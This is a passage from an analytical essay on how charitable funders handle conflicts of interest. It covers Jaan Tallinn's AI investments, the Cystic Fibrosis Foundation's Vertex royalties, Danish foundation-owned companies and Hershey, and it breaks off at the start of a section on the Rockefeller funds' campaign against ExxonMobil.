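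Tallinn originally invested to gain influence. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the beginning, because he welcomed a company focused on safety but worried that another competitor could speed up the race. He did not take a board seat, but argued for giving one to a safety researcher he trusted.

By the time of the interview, Tallinn thought the plan had failed. A group he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and other AI labs he had funded had not signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, but he was no longer sure anyone should be building the kind of AI systems these labs were developing.

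In a later online exchange, Tallinn gave a defence much closer to mission hedging. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him. He also said he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI progresses faster. Together, those last two claims amount to Roth Tran's condition for holding more of an industry.

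Tallinn accepted one criticism as fair, that a person in his position should consider what would happen if everyone who reasoned the same way followed the same policy. Roth Tran discusses a similar test, which William Irvine proposed in a 1987 article on the ethics of investing. She answers that all the foundations opposing an industry probably have too little money between them to make it more harmful. This answer is good for oil or tobacco shares but weaker for Anthropic's first round, in which a few investors supplied all the money.

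A critic in the exchange argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI could have agreed not to help start another company. Tallinn replied that the founders would have raised an equivalent amount anyway, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought they had preferred investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The critic came to agree that Anthropic could probably have raised the money from venture capitalists.

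The critic said that investing could look like an endorsement, and Tallinn acknowledged that this had given him pause. He called it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Venture capitalists could have replaced his money much more easily than that kind of reputation. Still, a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

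The critic also questioned whether the safety work Tallinn paid for had made up for any extra competition between AI companies. Tallinn agreed that this was uncertain, and said the people who evaluate grants for him regularly debate whether a project will do more good than harm. The critic suggested he publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. Tallinn replied that he could not remember having such concerns about a start-up outside AI, and did not say whether he would publish the ones he had about AI companies.

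Tallinn has also said that he tries not to accelerate AI companies and always remains a small investor. That is hard to reconcile with his lead role in Anthropic's first funding round, even if other people supplied much of the money.

### Selling in time

Roth Tran's model assumes that the foundation can spend its gains immediately. An owner of listed shares can do nearly the same, but a start-up's investors may have to wait years for a chance to sell. Tallinn admitted that this was a big constraint on his giving and that his policy "does not work too well" if advanced AI arrives very soon, which is when he expects his money to be most needed.

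A delay in spending even part of the money can eliminate the hedge's benefit. If the foundation in the example could not spend 18% of the money it would have in a boom until it was too late to help, the industry asset would do no more good than the neutral one.

The funder must also be willing to sell. Waiting is tempting in a boom, when the shares have risen a lot and may look likely to rise further. One critic of AI safety donors mocked the investor who always intends to sell and donate, but never while the price is rising. The 5% legal minimum payout would still let a foundation keep nearly all of its gains from the boom invested.

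### Keeping an independent judgment

Mission hedging deliberately creates the conflict of interest that Thompson describes, and it works best when the holding is large. Roth Tran warns in a footnote that a foundation's staff may put less effort into fighting a company if they know their salaries depend on its shares. She also suggests replacing the shares with stock options, or with shares in other companies that tend to rise with them. Those substitutes might look better to the public, but the staff would still benefit when the harmful industry did well.

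Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, partly because he did not want the investment to bias what he thought and said in the company's favour. He also did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea. One person replied that he could have invested and criticised the company publicly. Another answered that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later funding rounds, and that an investor who lobbies for regulation may be lobbying against their own financial interests.

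Tallinn's public statements are some evidence that an investor can remain critical. In the Semafor interview, he said that Anthropic was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and called for governments to limit the computing power companies may use to train new models. Such a limit could have reduced the value of his shares. But he was already very rich and had held these views for more than a decade, so a grant officer whose salary depended on the shares might find it much harder to speak out.

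## The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalties from Vertex

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US charity, funded a drug company because it wanted the product, whereas Tallinn invested in AI companies despite fearing what they might build. Cystic fibrosis is a deadly inherited disease in which sticky mucus builds up in the lungs and other organs. In the 1990s drug companies were reluctant to work on it, so the foundation paid one of them to look for a treatment in return for a share of future sales. It later sold most of that share for $3.3 billion. By then, the first drug cost about $300,000 a year.

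### How the foundation paid for a drug

Disease charities had traditionally given their research money to universities and hospitals. In venture philanthropy, a charity pays a for-profit company, so that the company risks less of its own money on a project it might otherwise refuse. Robert Beall, then the foundation's president, phoned drug companies to find a partner, and only two called back, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*. The foundation already had some experience of such deals, having helped develop an inhaled antibiotic called TOBI in the 1990s and earned royalties from it, as the medical magazine Proto (2013) reported.

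Aurora Biosciences, a small San Diego company that could test thousands of chemicals a day, was one willing partner. The foundation first gave it $2 million to develop a suitable test. In May 2000 the two signed a five-year agreement worth about $30 million, or about $46.9 million if the drugs reached certain clinical milestones. Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000) called this the largest drug discovery contract a health charity had ever awarded.

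The contract between the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Aurora Biosciences (2000) divided the search for a drug into stages. Aurora had to build a test for a biological target, find chemicals that affected the target, improve the best of them, and produce a candidate fit for clinical development. The foundation paid for Aurora's scientists throughout and owed a further fee at each stage. Independent chemists advised the foundation on whether Aurora had reached a milestone, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute. Once the foundation had paid all the fees for a candidate, it would hold a worldwide licence to make and sell the resulting cystic fibrosis drug.

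The foundation gave up that licence four years later, when a new contract with Vertex Pharmaceuticals replaced the old one (Vertex 2004). Vertex, a larger drug company in Massachusetts, had bought Aurora in 2001. It now had the exclusive right to sell any resulting drug and would pay for the clinical trials. The foundation would contribute about $21.3 million to research in 2004 and 2005 and receive royalties starting at 4% of net sales (sales after discounts and rebates). It had half the seats on the joint research committee, but Vertex's vote settled most deadlocks.

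In 2005 Vertex chose the compound VX-770, which later became Kalydeco. The foundation then agreed to pay up to $13.3 million to speed up its development. The budget for 2006 and 2007 rose from $23.7 million to $67.8 million, so Vertex still had to cover most of the increase. In return, according to the amendment Vertex filed, the starting royalty rose to 6% and would reach 8% after total sales passed $1 billion. Vertex also promised the foundation a bonus of twice the $13.3 million, in two instalments as sales grew.

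US regulators approved Kalydeco in 2012, fourteen years after the foundation's first award to Aurora. The drug treats an underlying cause of the disease and not just its symptoms, but at first it helped only a small group of patients.

### What the investment returned

In November 2014 the foundation's affiliate sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma, a company that buys drug royalties. Royalty Pharma (2014) described the $3.3 billion cash deal as the largest royalty purchase ever completed in the drug industry. The sale covered Kalydeco and several drugs that Vertex was still developing.

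The foundation had committed $150 million to Vertex's research since 2000, according to BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014). Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014) put the total at more than $100 million. Based on the $150 million figure, the $3.3 billion sale brought the foundation 22 times what it put in. Even if it had paid the whole $150 million in May 2000, its return would have been about 24% a year.

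In November 2020 Royalty Pharma bought the foundation's remaining interest for $575 million, plus a possible $75 million later. The two royalty sales brought in nearly $3.9 billion before that later payment, or about 26 times the investment. That multiple excludes the royalties the foundation collected before 2014, but it also covers only the foundation's most successful investment. The foundation put $450 million into drug companies altogether, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*, and the two sales brought in a little under nine times that amount.

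### The conflict over price

A royalty on sales gives a charity a direct interest in the price. Suppose Vertex received $300,000 a year for each patient and paid the foundation 8%, or $24,000. If Vertex cut the price to $200,000, the foundation would lose $8,000 a year for every patient already taking the drug. It would recover that money only if the lower price brought in many more patients.

The foundation also spoke for those patients. Under the 2004 contract, it had to send representatives to Vertex's meetings with drug regulators if Vertex asked and thought their attendance would help get a drug approved. It also had to try to bring its network of clinical researchers into the trials. Patients badly wanted an effective drug, so the foundation might have supported approval even without a royalty. But a regulator listening to a patient group would want to know that the group stood to earn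 money if the drug was approved.

Paul Quinton, who had cystic fibrosis and studied it at the University of California, wanted the foundation to do more to lower the drug's price to a sustainable level. He also had "some concern about the possible appearance of a conflict" (New York Times, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most*, 2014). Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the windfall came from the drug's very high price as well as its success, and that the price hurt many families, including some who had donated to the foundation. He told WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* that the model was too new for anyone to be sure what the foundation owed its members and donors.

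The foundation had a real conflict of interest by Thompson's definition, because its income depended on the price its patients and their insurers had to pay. Quinton's worry was about appearances, which is a weaker objection than a charge that the royalties influenced the foundation, and Thompson would want more than an appearance. The foundation raised about $130 million a year, according to The Diane Rehm Show's *The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2014), so the $3.3 billion from the royalties equaled about 25 years of fundraising.

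Beall replied that the foundation had no power to set the price. The contract supports this, since it left sales entirely to Vertex. The foundation also had no controlling stake that would have let it replace Vertex's directors. But the foundation had negotiated that contract. The chapter on sales has sections on marketing, royalties, sales reports and even the possible sale of the foundation's royalty rights, but none on price. In 2006, when the foundation had more money to offer, it got faster development and a higher royalty.

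The foundation might not have been able to get a price limit. Only two companies had returned Beall's calls, and Vertex was about to spend far more on trials than the foundation was. A limit would have made that spending less attractive, and Vertex might have dropped the project. The foundation could still have asked for something milder, such as a promise to supply the drug to patients whose insurers refused to pay. Vertex redacted many of the contract's terms, so outsiders don't know everything the foundation got.

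Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?* relayed another criticism, that the foundation should have used its royalties as leverage for a lower price instead of selling them. Even if the foundation had given up its whole 8%, Vertex could only have cut a $300,000 price to $276,000 without being worse off. The foundation's reputation with patients, doctors and regulators was probably worth more to Vertex than the 8%. Vertex would have risked losing that benefit if the foundation had campaigned publicly against the price, but the royalties gave the foundation a reason not to.

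The contract did more to protect the research findings. Either side could publish results after showing the other a draft. If the other side objected that a paper would damage the drug's commercial prospects, the two chief executives had to try to agree. If they couldn't, the side that wanted to publish its own findings made the final decision. But it could not reveal the other's confidential information, and Vertex owned most of what its scientists discovered.

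### Whether the sale ended the conflict

A parent in an online discussion, *CFF 3.3 billion dollars*, argued that a lump sum freed the foundation from any appearance of wanting to keep Kalydeco expensive. This is a good argument for selling. After a complete sale, a price cut would cost Royalty Pharma money, not the foundation, so the foundation would have no financial reason to defend the high price. It would still keep what it had already gained from that price, which was what Emanuel objected to.

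The 2014 sale reduced the foundation's financial interest in Vertex's sales but did not end it. The foundation remained eligible for further, undisclosed payments from Vertex, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014). Until the second sale, Royalty Pharma also owed it half the royalties on any Vertex cystic fibrosis sales above $5.8 billion in a calendar year (Royalty Pharma, 2020). At a royalty of 10%, the foundation would have received $50 million a year for each $1 billion of sales above that threshold. Sales were only about $4 billion in 2019, so they would have had to grow by nearly half before the foundation received any of these royalties.

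A fair test of whether royalties softened the foundation's stance on price would therefore compare its conduct before and after November 2020, rather than 2014. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a charity with no royalties left might still avoid a fight with Vertex to keep the company developing cystic fibrosis drugs.

The second sale may have cost the foundation a lot of money. Vertex reported $2.91 billion in product revenue in the last quarter of 2024, an annual rate of about $11.6 billion. If nearly all of this came from cystic fibrosis drugs and the royalty was 10%, the share the foundation sold would have been worth roughly $290 million a year. The foundation sold it for about two years' worth of such payments.

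Vertex attributed the 17% rise in its US revenue that quarter partly to higher prices, net of discounts. Patients and insurers thus continued to face rising prices after the foundation had sold its royalties. Royalty Pharma bought the rights in perpetuity, so royalties that once funded cystic fibrosis research now go to its shareholders.

### What patients gained

The case for the foundation begins with the drugs. A second drug, approved in 2015, offered significant relief to half of all people with the disease, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, which also said the drugs might double some patients' life expectancy. Philanthropy Roundtable admired the foundation's approach, and the drugs were too new for anyone to have measured their effect on life expectancy. But a treatment for the cause of a deadly disease is an enormous benefit, even at a bad price, and Aurora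 might never have started looking for one without the foundation's money.

The windfall also paid for more research. The foundation planned to spend it on one-time treatments and on patient access and education. Five years after the sale, it had set up a $500 million research fund, according to Endpoints News' *Buoyed by blockbuster Vertex payments, the CF Foundation seeds new advances*. Cystic Fibrosis News Today's *The CF Foundation Deserves Unending Praise For Its $3.3 Billion Royalty Sale* (2015) praised the foundation for the sale but accepted that the New York Times had raised a serious issue.

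A drug royalty, unlike a mission hedge, pays when a treatment works. The foundation could still use the money well because the early drugs left many patients without a treatment. If Kalydeco had cured everyone, the foundation would have had no work left to spend the $3.3 billion on.

The royalties also made the foundation less dependent on its donors. A 5% return on $3.3 billion is $165 million a year, more than the foundation had been raising from the public. That frees it to fund slow or risky research, but it also means that families who dislike the foundation's position on drug prices have less influence over it when they withhold donations.

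The foundation had protected patients well against one danger, which was that Vertex would lose interest. If Vertex stopped reasonable work on a type of drug for more than 180 days in a row, the foundation could claim an exclusive worldwide licence to develop and sell the compounds. Vertex would then have to hand over its data, test procedures and any stocks of the chemicals. The foundation would owe Vertex a payment, but it could take the work to another company.

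Kenneth Schaner, the lawyer who worked on the Aurora deal, said in Scientific American's *Disease Charities Bargain for New Drug Profits* that a charity might negotiate a return of six times its investment. These charities also wanted to make sure a therapy would reach patients if something happened to the company. The licence provided that protection only until the drug was finished. It gave the foundation no remedy if Vertex succeeded and then charged more than patients could afford.

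The foundation and Vertex both wanted the same drug to exist, and if they disagreed, it was about the price. The foundation had never set out to restrain the drug industry, and its royalties rose as more patients got treatment. An anti-smoking charity with a royalty on cigarettes would be in a much worse position, because it would lose income whenever it persuaded someone to quit.

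## Foundations that own controlling stakes in companies

Beall defended the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation by saying that it had no power over Vertex's prices. An industrial foundation, which owns a controlling stake in a company, can't use that defence because it can replace the company's directors. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls one of the world's largest brewers.

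Industrial foundations exist in many countries but are most common in Denmark. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018) estimated that the companies they control provided 5% of Danish jobs but did half of the country's research and development and made up 70% of the value of its stock market.

### How an industrial foundation works

The founder of a company usually creates the foundation to secure the company's future, sometimes because no heir is able or willing to take over. The founder gives the foundation shares and cannot take them back. The foundation has no owner, so nobody can inherit or sell it.

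Most charters give the foundation both a business purpose, which is to preserve and develop the company, and a charitable one, such as supporting research, education or art. Thomsen writes in an article on the Carlsberg Foundation's website that some foundations also benefit the founder's descendants. The business purpose makes these foundations very different from the Gates Foundation, which held oil shares only for the money. A Danish board that protects its company may be doing what its charter requires.

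A foundation's board usually chooses its own new members, so outsiders have little say in who runs it. The Carlsberg Foundation is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its board. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports that Danish foundations pay their directors a fixed fee and give them no shares or stock options. So the directors don't get richer when the company does well, although they may enjoy the prestige and have more money to give away.

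Many of the companies have two classes of shares, which let the foundation keep control while outsiders supply most of the capital. Suppose a company issues 100 A shares with ten votes each, which the foundation keeps, and sells 300 B shares with one vote each. The foundation has 1,000 of the 1,300 votes, or 77%, but receives only a quarter of the dividends. If it made the company give up $100 million of dividends for the public good, the foundation would lose $25 million and the outside investors $75 million, so the investors would have good reason to object. Thomsen reports that large investors have refused to take part in such share issues in recent decades, so companies have stopped making them.

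These foundations use dividends to pay for their grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $0.8 billion from Novo Nordisk and its other investments in 2024, and made about $1.2 billion in grants (Eldar and Ørberg, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, 2026).

A Danish government agency, the Foundation Authority, checks that each foundation obeys the law and its own charter. It can demand any information, send in an outside auditor and, in rare cases, replace the board. A foundation also needs the authority's approval to change its charter. But the authority cannot overrule a business decision, even if it objects to what the company sells.

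### Control for income and control for a purpose

The legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two models of nonprofit control. In the income-generating model, the company tries to make as much money as its competitors, and the nonprofit spends its share of the profits on charity. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg fit this model. In the socially oriented model, the nonprofit uses its votes to make the company itself serve a social purpose, even when that reduces profit.

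A trust holds the voting stock of the clothing company Patagonia and is supposed to keep the company's production environmentally sustainable. A separate nonprofit receives 98% of the profits and spends them on conservation.

The income model is puzzling because most such foundations could sell the company and buy a much safer mix of investments. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a controlling owner can decide when the company pays dividends, whereas a small shareholder has to accept whatever companies pay in a recession. They think famous brands and patented medicines earn money steadily enough for a foundation to rely on them. However, a foundation can't rely on dividends from an unprofitable company even if it controls it, and medicines eventually lose their patent protection.

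The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, eventually sold its own drug company. The company needed to reinvest its profits to compete internationally, while the trust wanted steady income for its charitable work and had all its money in one business. In March 1995 the trust sold its remaining shares to Glaxo, a rival drug company. The trust is now one of Europe's largest nonprofits and funds its work from a diversified portfolio. A foundation can therefore do very well after giving up control of a company, although some charters forbid giving it up.

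A foundation that wants to restrain its company needs the socially oriented model. Under the income model, any restraint that reduces the company's profits also reduces the money available for grants, so the staff who make the grants have a reason to oppose the restraint.

The socially oriented model works most easily when customers pay for a company's restraint. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian foundation, controls a company that certifies safety in shipping and energy, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation in Britain controls a similar one. High standards are a large part of what these companies sell. A foundation that owned a brewery and wanted people to drink less would not have this advantage.

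A nonprofit can restrain a company without receiving its profits. At Cafédirect, a British seller of fair-trade coffee and tea, a nonprofit holds a "golden share" that lets it veto fundamental changes that would compromise the company's ethical sourcing. The nonprofit has little or no right to the profits, so it has almost nothing to lose financially by using the veto. This seems better suited to restraining a company than an ordinary controlling stake, although the veto doesn't cover everyday decisions.

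Eldar and Ørberg see outside investors as the main threat to a company's social purpose. If a company depends on investors' capital, its nonprofit owner may not dare to use its votes, which is how they interpret the nonprofit board's defeat at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One protection is to limit the investors' votes. Better Society Capital, a British firm that invests in social enterprises, gives a nonprofit trust 80% of the votes and caps the voting stake of commercial investors at 5%. It also limits payments to shareholders to half of its cumulative earnings after tax.

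Even a nonprofit with secure control has to know whether the company is doing what it promised. An inspector can check whether a lender serves poor customers, but Eldar and Ørberg accept that it is harder to certify that a company is developing a new technology responsibly. They want government supervisors to do more of the monitoring.

### What the Copenhagen studies found

Most of the statistical research comes from Copenhagen Business School and concerns the income model. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, tested whether foundation ownership was associated with long-term management. They followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012, leaving out financial firms and very small ones.

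They compared these companies with about 50,000 other limited companies, then with large companies only, and then with family firms, which they defined broadly as companies in which a family owned at least 5%. The estimates below adjust for size, profitability and industry.

| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other companies | Large companies | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation over time in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
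| Managers leaving per year | 0.070 fewer | 0.077 fewer | 0.027 fewer |
| Share of assets financed by owners, not debt | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Closures and takeovers | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |

The difference in debt is substantial, given that the average company in the sample financed 42% of its assets with its owners' money. The other differences are smaller, especially when foundation-owned companies are compared with family firms. A broader index of long-term behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 for foundation-owned companies and 0.46 for the rest.

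Managers were more likely to leave any company after a year of losses, but the increase was larger at foundation-owned companies, so foundation boards were not simply lenient with managers. The combined estimates imply that foundation-owned companies lost, on average, about 0.07 more managers than family firms in the year after a loss. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives.

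The most striking result was that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison favors foundation-owned companies, because founders often set up a foundation only about 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never got one. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others.

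That is a large gap, but it still doesn't prove that the foundations caused it. Founders may choose a foundation for a company that is already stable and carefully run. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against forcing the structure on companies that it doesn't suit, but they recommend that governments consider removing barriers to it.

The article did not at first disclose that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the larger project behind it. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added the disclosure in January 2019. The funders included the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation and the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns another drug company. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and they said they had worked without interference.

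This was a conflict of interest by Thompson's definition, because the funders could benefit from a favourable finding and from the policy advice. There is no sign that it distorted the results. The researchers reported the small effects along with the large ones and explained the main weakness in their survival figures. But readers needed to know about the funding from the start, particularly because the article recommended more favourable policy towards organisations like the funders.

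Economists would not expect foundation-owned companies to do well financially, because the foundation's board has no personal stake in the profits and no outsider can buy the company and dismiss the board. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found it striking that self-appointing boards had long had complete control of so many successful companies. Their 2013 working paper tested an explanation on 113 Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008.

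Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more "managerial distance", meaning the degree to which the foundation has an identity separate from its company. Distance is low when the same people sit on both boards, and higher when the boards are separate, outside investors own some of the shares, or the foundation has charitable goals of its own. They think a separate board sees the company much as a profit-seeking outside owner would, so it judges the managers more objectively.

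Separation has a drawback for a foundation that wants to restrain its company, because the more the board behaves like an outside investor, the more it concentrates on profit. Eldar and Ørberg cite a Forbes column by Tima Bansal, written after Novo Nordisk dismissed its chief executive in May 2025. Bansal attributed the success of such structures to a clear division of labour: "foundations advance social interests, businesses pursue profits". A board that accepts this division has no reason to ask whether the business is doing harm. To restrain the company, the board would still want to be independent of the managers, but it would need to judge them on more than their returns.

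### What profit and longevity prove

The evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen reviewed a study of Danish companies from 2000 to 2012 in which foundation-owned companies had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than others, but higher productivity. Large foundation-owned companies were more profitable than other large companies, while small ones were less profitable than other small companies. He concluded that foundation ownership is financially viable, which is a reasonable reading and contradicts economists who expected such companies to fail.

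Profit benefits the public only if the foundation gives some of it away. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of industrial foundations made no distributions in 1982. They put 78% of that year's income into strengthening their finances. Danish law has since become stricter, but the survey shows that a foundation can own a profitable company and give nothing to charity.

Longevity may be good for employees. Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies pay their staff well and fire them less often. Its value to everyone else depends on what the company makes. A drug company that survives for a century may benefit many patients, but a brewer that lasts as long sells a great deal of alcohol. Thomsen and colleagues treated survival as the ultimate measure of long-term success, which suits a founder who wants to preserve a company. A foundation that wanted to change an industry might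 reasonably count a company's survival as a failure.

A better test would be whether these foundations pay for research that could hurt their own companies. The Carlsberg Foundation supports scientific research, so it could fund studies of alcohol and cancer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could fund trials of cheaper alternatives to Novo Nordisk's drugs. The 2018 study measured debt, management and survival, none of which would show whether a foundation avoided such subjects. Researchers could check by comparing the two foundations' grants with those of Danish science funders that own no brewery or drug company.

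The Copenhagen project is slight evidence in the foundations' favour. Nine of them paid for research on their own form of ownership and promised not to interfere. But a poor result would probably have embarrassed them without reducing their companies' sales, so the project is weak evidence of how they would treat a study that threatened their income. The Carlsberg Foundation may be better placed than most to fund such a study, because a scientific academy appoints its board.

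### Control in use at Novo Nordisk and Hershey

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's most important use of its control was to refuse to sell. In the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies around the world were merging, and Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes to competitors such as Sanofi. Novo Nordisk considered mergers with several companies, including Bayer and Johnson & Johnson, but the foundation's board insisted on keeping control unless there was clear evidence that a sale would leave the foundation significantly better off.

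The company instead kept working on GLP-1 drugs, a risky new type of diabetes treatment. Competitors including Roche and Eli Lilly had abandoned similar projects because of severe side effects. The drugs eventually became Ozempic and Wegovy and made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest drug company.

Eldar and Ørberg think the foundation backed the gamble mainly because it wanted more long-term income. Its medical expertise gave it the confidence to take the risk. The decision also served both purposes in its charter, which requires it to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business and to support diabetes research in Danish hospitals. One successful gamble is weak evidence that foundations in general should keep control of companies, and the Wellcome Trust prospered after giving up control.

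The episode also doesn't show what the foundation would do if its two purposes conflicted. Drug prices could easily cause such a conflict, as they did for the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has the votes to insist on a lower price for Wegovy, but its charter gives it a reason not to. Although a lower price would help patients and health services, it could reduce the dividends that pay for medical research.

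In the United States, the best-known example is the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. The trust's income supports the Milton Hershey School, which provides free education and care for children in need. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, and the trustees dropped the plan.

The trustees could easily defend the attempted sale as serving the trust's mission. They said they wanted to diversify because more than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey shares. The attorney general's opposition had more to do with the company's home town, which depended on Hershey for jobs. The public interest in the business conflicted with the charity's financial interest, and the public interest prevailed.

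The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used the attempted sale for an event study, which measures how a company's share price moves around a piece of news. They concluded that the trust's control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen objected that the study covered only one event at one company. They added that Hershey's shares had strongly outperformed the industry and the Dow Jones Industrial Average over the four years around the attempted sale.

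Their first objection is good, but the second is less convincing. A company can beat its industry under one owner and still be worth more to another. Bidders also often pay extra for control, so a higher price during an attempted sale does not necessarily mean the existing owner has managed the company badly.

Later disputes at Hershey were about whether the trustees were serving the school properly. The attorney general's office questioned their pay, length of service and possible conflicts of interest, and in 2016 several long-serving trustees agreed to leave. The trust has no mission to reduce sugar consumption, so neither episode shows a foundation trying to restrain its own company.

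### Why US law limits control and Danish law allows it

Industrial foundations were common in the United States until Congress restricted them in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. A private foundation now faces a tax of up to 200% if it owns more than 20% of a company's voting shares and does not sell the excess in time. The rule doesn't apply to Hershey's trust, which belongs to a different category of charity.

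A 1965 Treasury Department report had set out the reasons. Some foundations kept putting profits back into their businesses and postponed their charitable work indefinitely. Others were in effect family companies with a tax advantage, whose managers paid more attention to the business than to the grants. The Treasury also worried that a donor who owned shares in the same company as the foundation could combine the foundation's votes with his own to control the company, or discourage the foundation from selling because a sale might lower the value of his shares.

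Eldar and Ørberg accept that these dangers were real but think Congress chose the wrong remedy. The Treasury relied on anecdotes from a time when the law had no strong rules against donors enriching themselves through a foundation. Eldar and Ørberg consider a large donor a threat only if he also has a financial stake in the company. But Congress restricted foundations with a major donor and left public charities largely free to control companies with outside investors.

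The Newman's Own exception, named after the food company whose profits all go to charity, took effect in 2018. Eldar and Ørberg credit it to the Philanthropic Enterprise Act of 2017. It lets a private foundation own a whole company if the company pays the foundation all of its net operating income. The foundation's major donors and their families must not control both the foundation and the company. Because the company has no outside shareholders, nobody can press it to put other investors first. But it can't raise money by selling shares, and it has less to reinvest. Novo Nordisk could not have used this exception because it has outside shareholders.

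The United States also lets private foundations make investments whose main purpose is charitable, such as cheap loans to disadvantaged small businesses. The foundation must monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on it. Eldar and Ørberg say the cost of complying often deters foundations from making these investments.

Danish law deals with the same dangers through supervision. A foundation may control a company and share ownership with outside investors, but at least a third of the foundation's board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family. The foundation must make reasonable distributions, though the law sets no fixed percentage like the American 5%. Donors can also sue if the foundation fails to pursue its purpose.

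The supervisors have sometimes enforced the duty to distribute. One foundation had paid out nothing after years of large profits, and argued that fierce competition forced it to build up its businesses. The supervisors ordered it to start giving. Another owned a company that distributed only 6% of its surplus, half of which went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company was investing and making its own donations. The supervisors replied that the foundation should have used its power as a shareholder to get a larger payout. A third spent all its income on a holiday house used mainly by its board members, and had to sell it after the supervisors intervened.

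Researchers disagree about how strict this system is. In 2013, Hansmann and Thomsen described the regulation as light and said a foundation could reinvest as much as it liked. Eldar and Ørberg think the duty to distribute is rigorously enforced. The first two cases appear in a 2009 legal commentary, so supervisors were already intervening before Hansmann and Thomsen wrote. But three cases are too few to show that supervisors usually catch a foundation that hoards its money.

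Both countries' rules are mainly about whether the money reaches the charity. Neither the American tax nor the Danish duty to distribute would stop a foundation from owning a company that worked against the aims of its grants, as long as the foundation paid out enough. A Danish founder who wanted the foundation to restrain the company would have to write that purpose into the charter, so that the Foundation Authority could enforce it. If the charter required only a strong company and generous grants, a board that cut profits to reduce harm might have to justify that decision.

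## The Rockefeller funds' exit from oil and campaign against ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil is the largest direct descendant of Standard Oil, which made John D. Rockefeller's fortune. Unlike the Danish foundations, his heirs and their charities did not have enough votes to change the company, and its other shareholders could outvote them on climate change. Two of the family's charities eventually sold their oil shares, and both helped pay journalists to investigate what oil companies had known about the climate.

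### Three charities with one name

John D. Rockefeller founded the Rockefeller Foundation, the oldest of the three, more than a century ago. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund dates from 1940 and had $860 million in 2014, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Review Finds Impact Investing, Fossil Fuel Divestment Do Not Harm Returns*. The Rockefeller Family Fund is much smaller but campaigned the most against Exxon. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Another Rockefeller Fund Divests from Fossil Fuels*, it had $130 million in 2016 and is a public charity. The 5% payout rule for private foundations therefore does not apply to it.

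Exxon's defenders often blamed "the Rockefellers" as a group. David Kaiser and Lee Wasserman, the Family Fund's president and director, objected in a two-part essay in The New York Review of Books in December 2016. They wrote that family members led the boards of both funds, but that the funds were independent of each other and the family's more than 270 living members rarely agreed on anything.

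### From resolutions to selling

Some of those relatives first tried to persuade Exxon as shareholders. For more than ten years they met its senior executives, including chief executive Rex Tillerson, and urged them to admit the danger of climate change and invest seriously in clean energy. When the talks failed, they proposed resolutions at the company's annual meetings. By May 2008, the Wall Street Journal was writing about a "Rockefeller Rebellion". Most of the adults in the family supported the resolutions, but Exxon fought and defeated every one.

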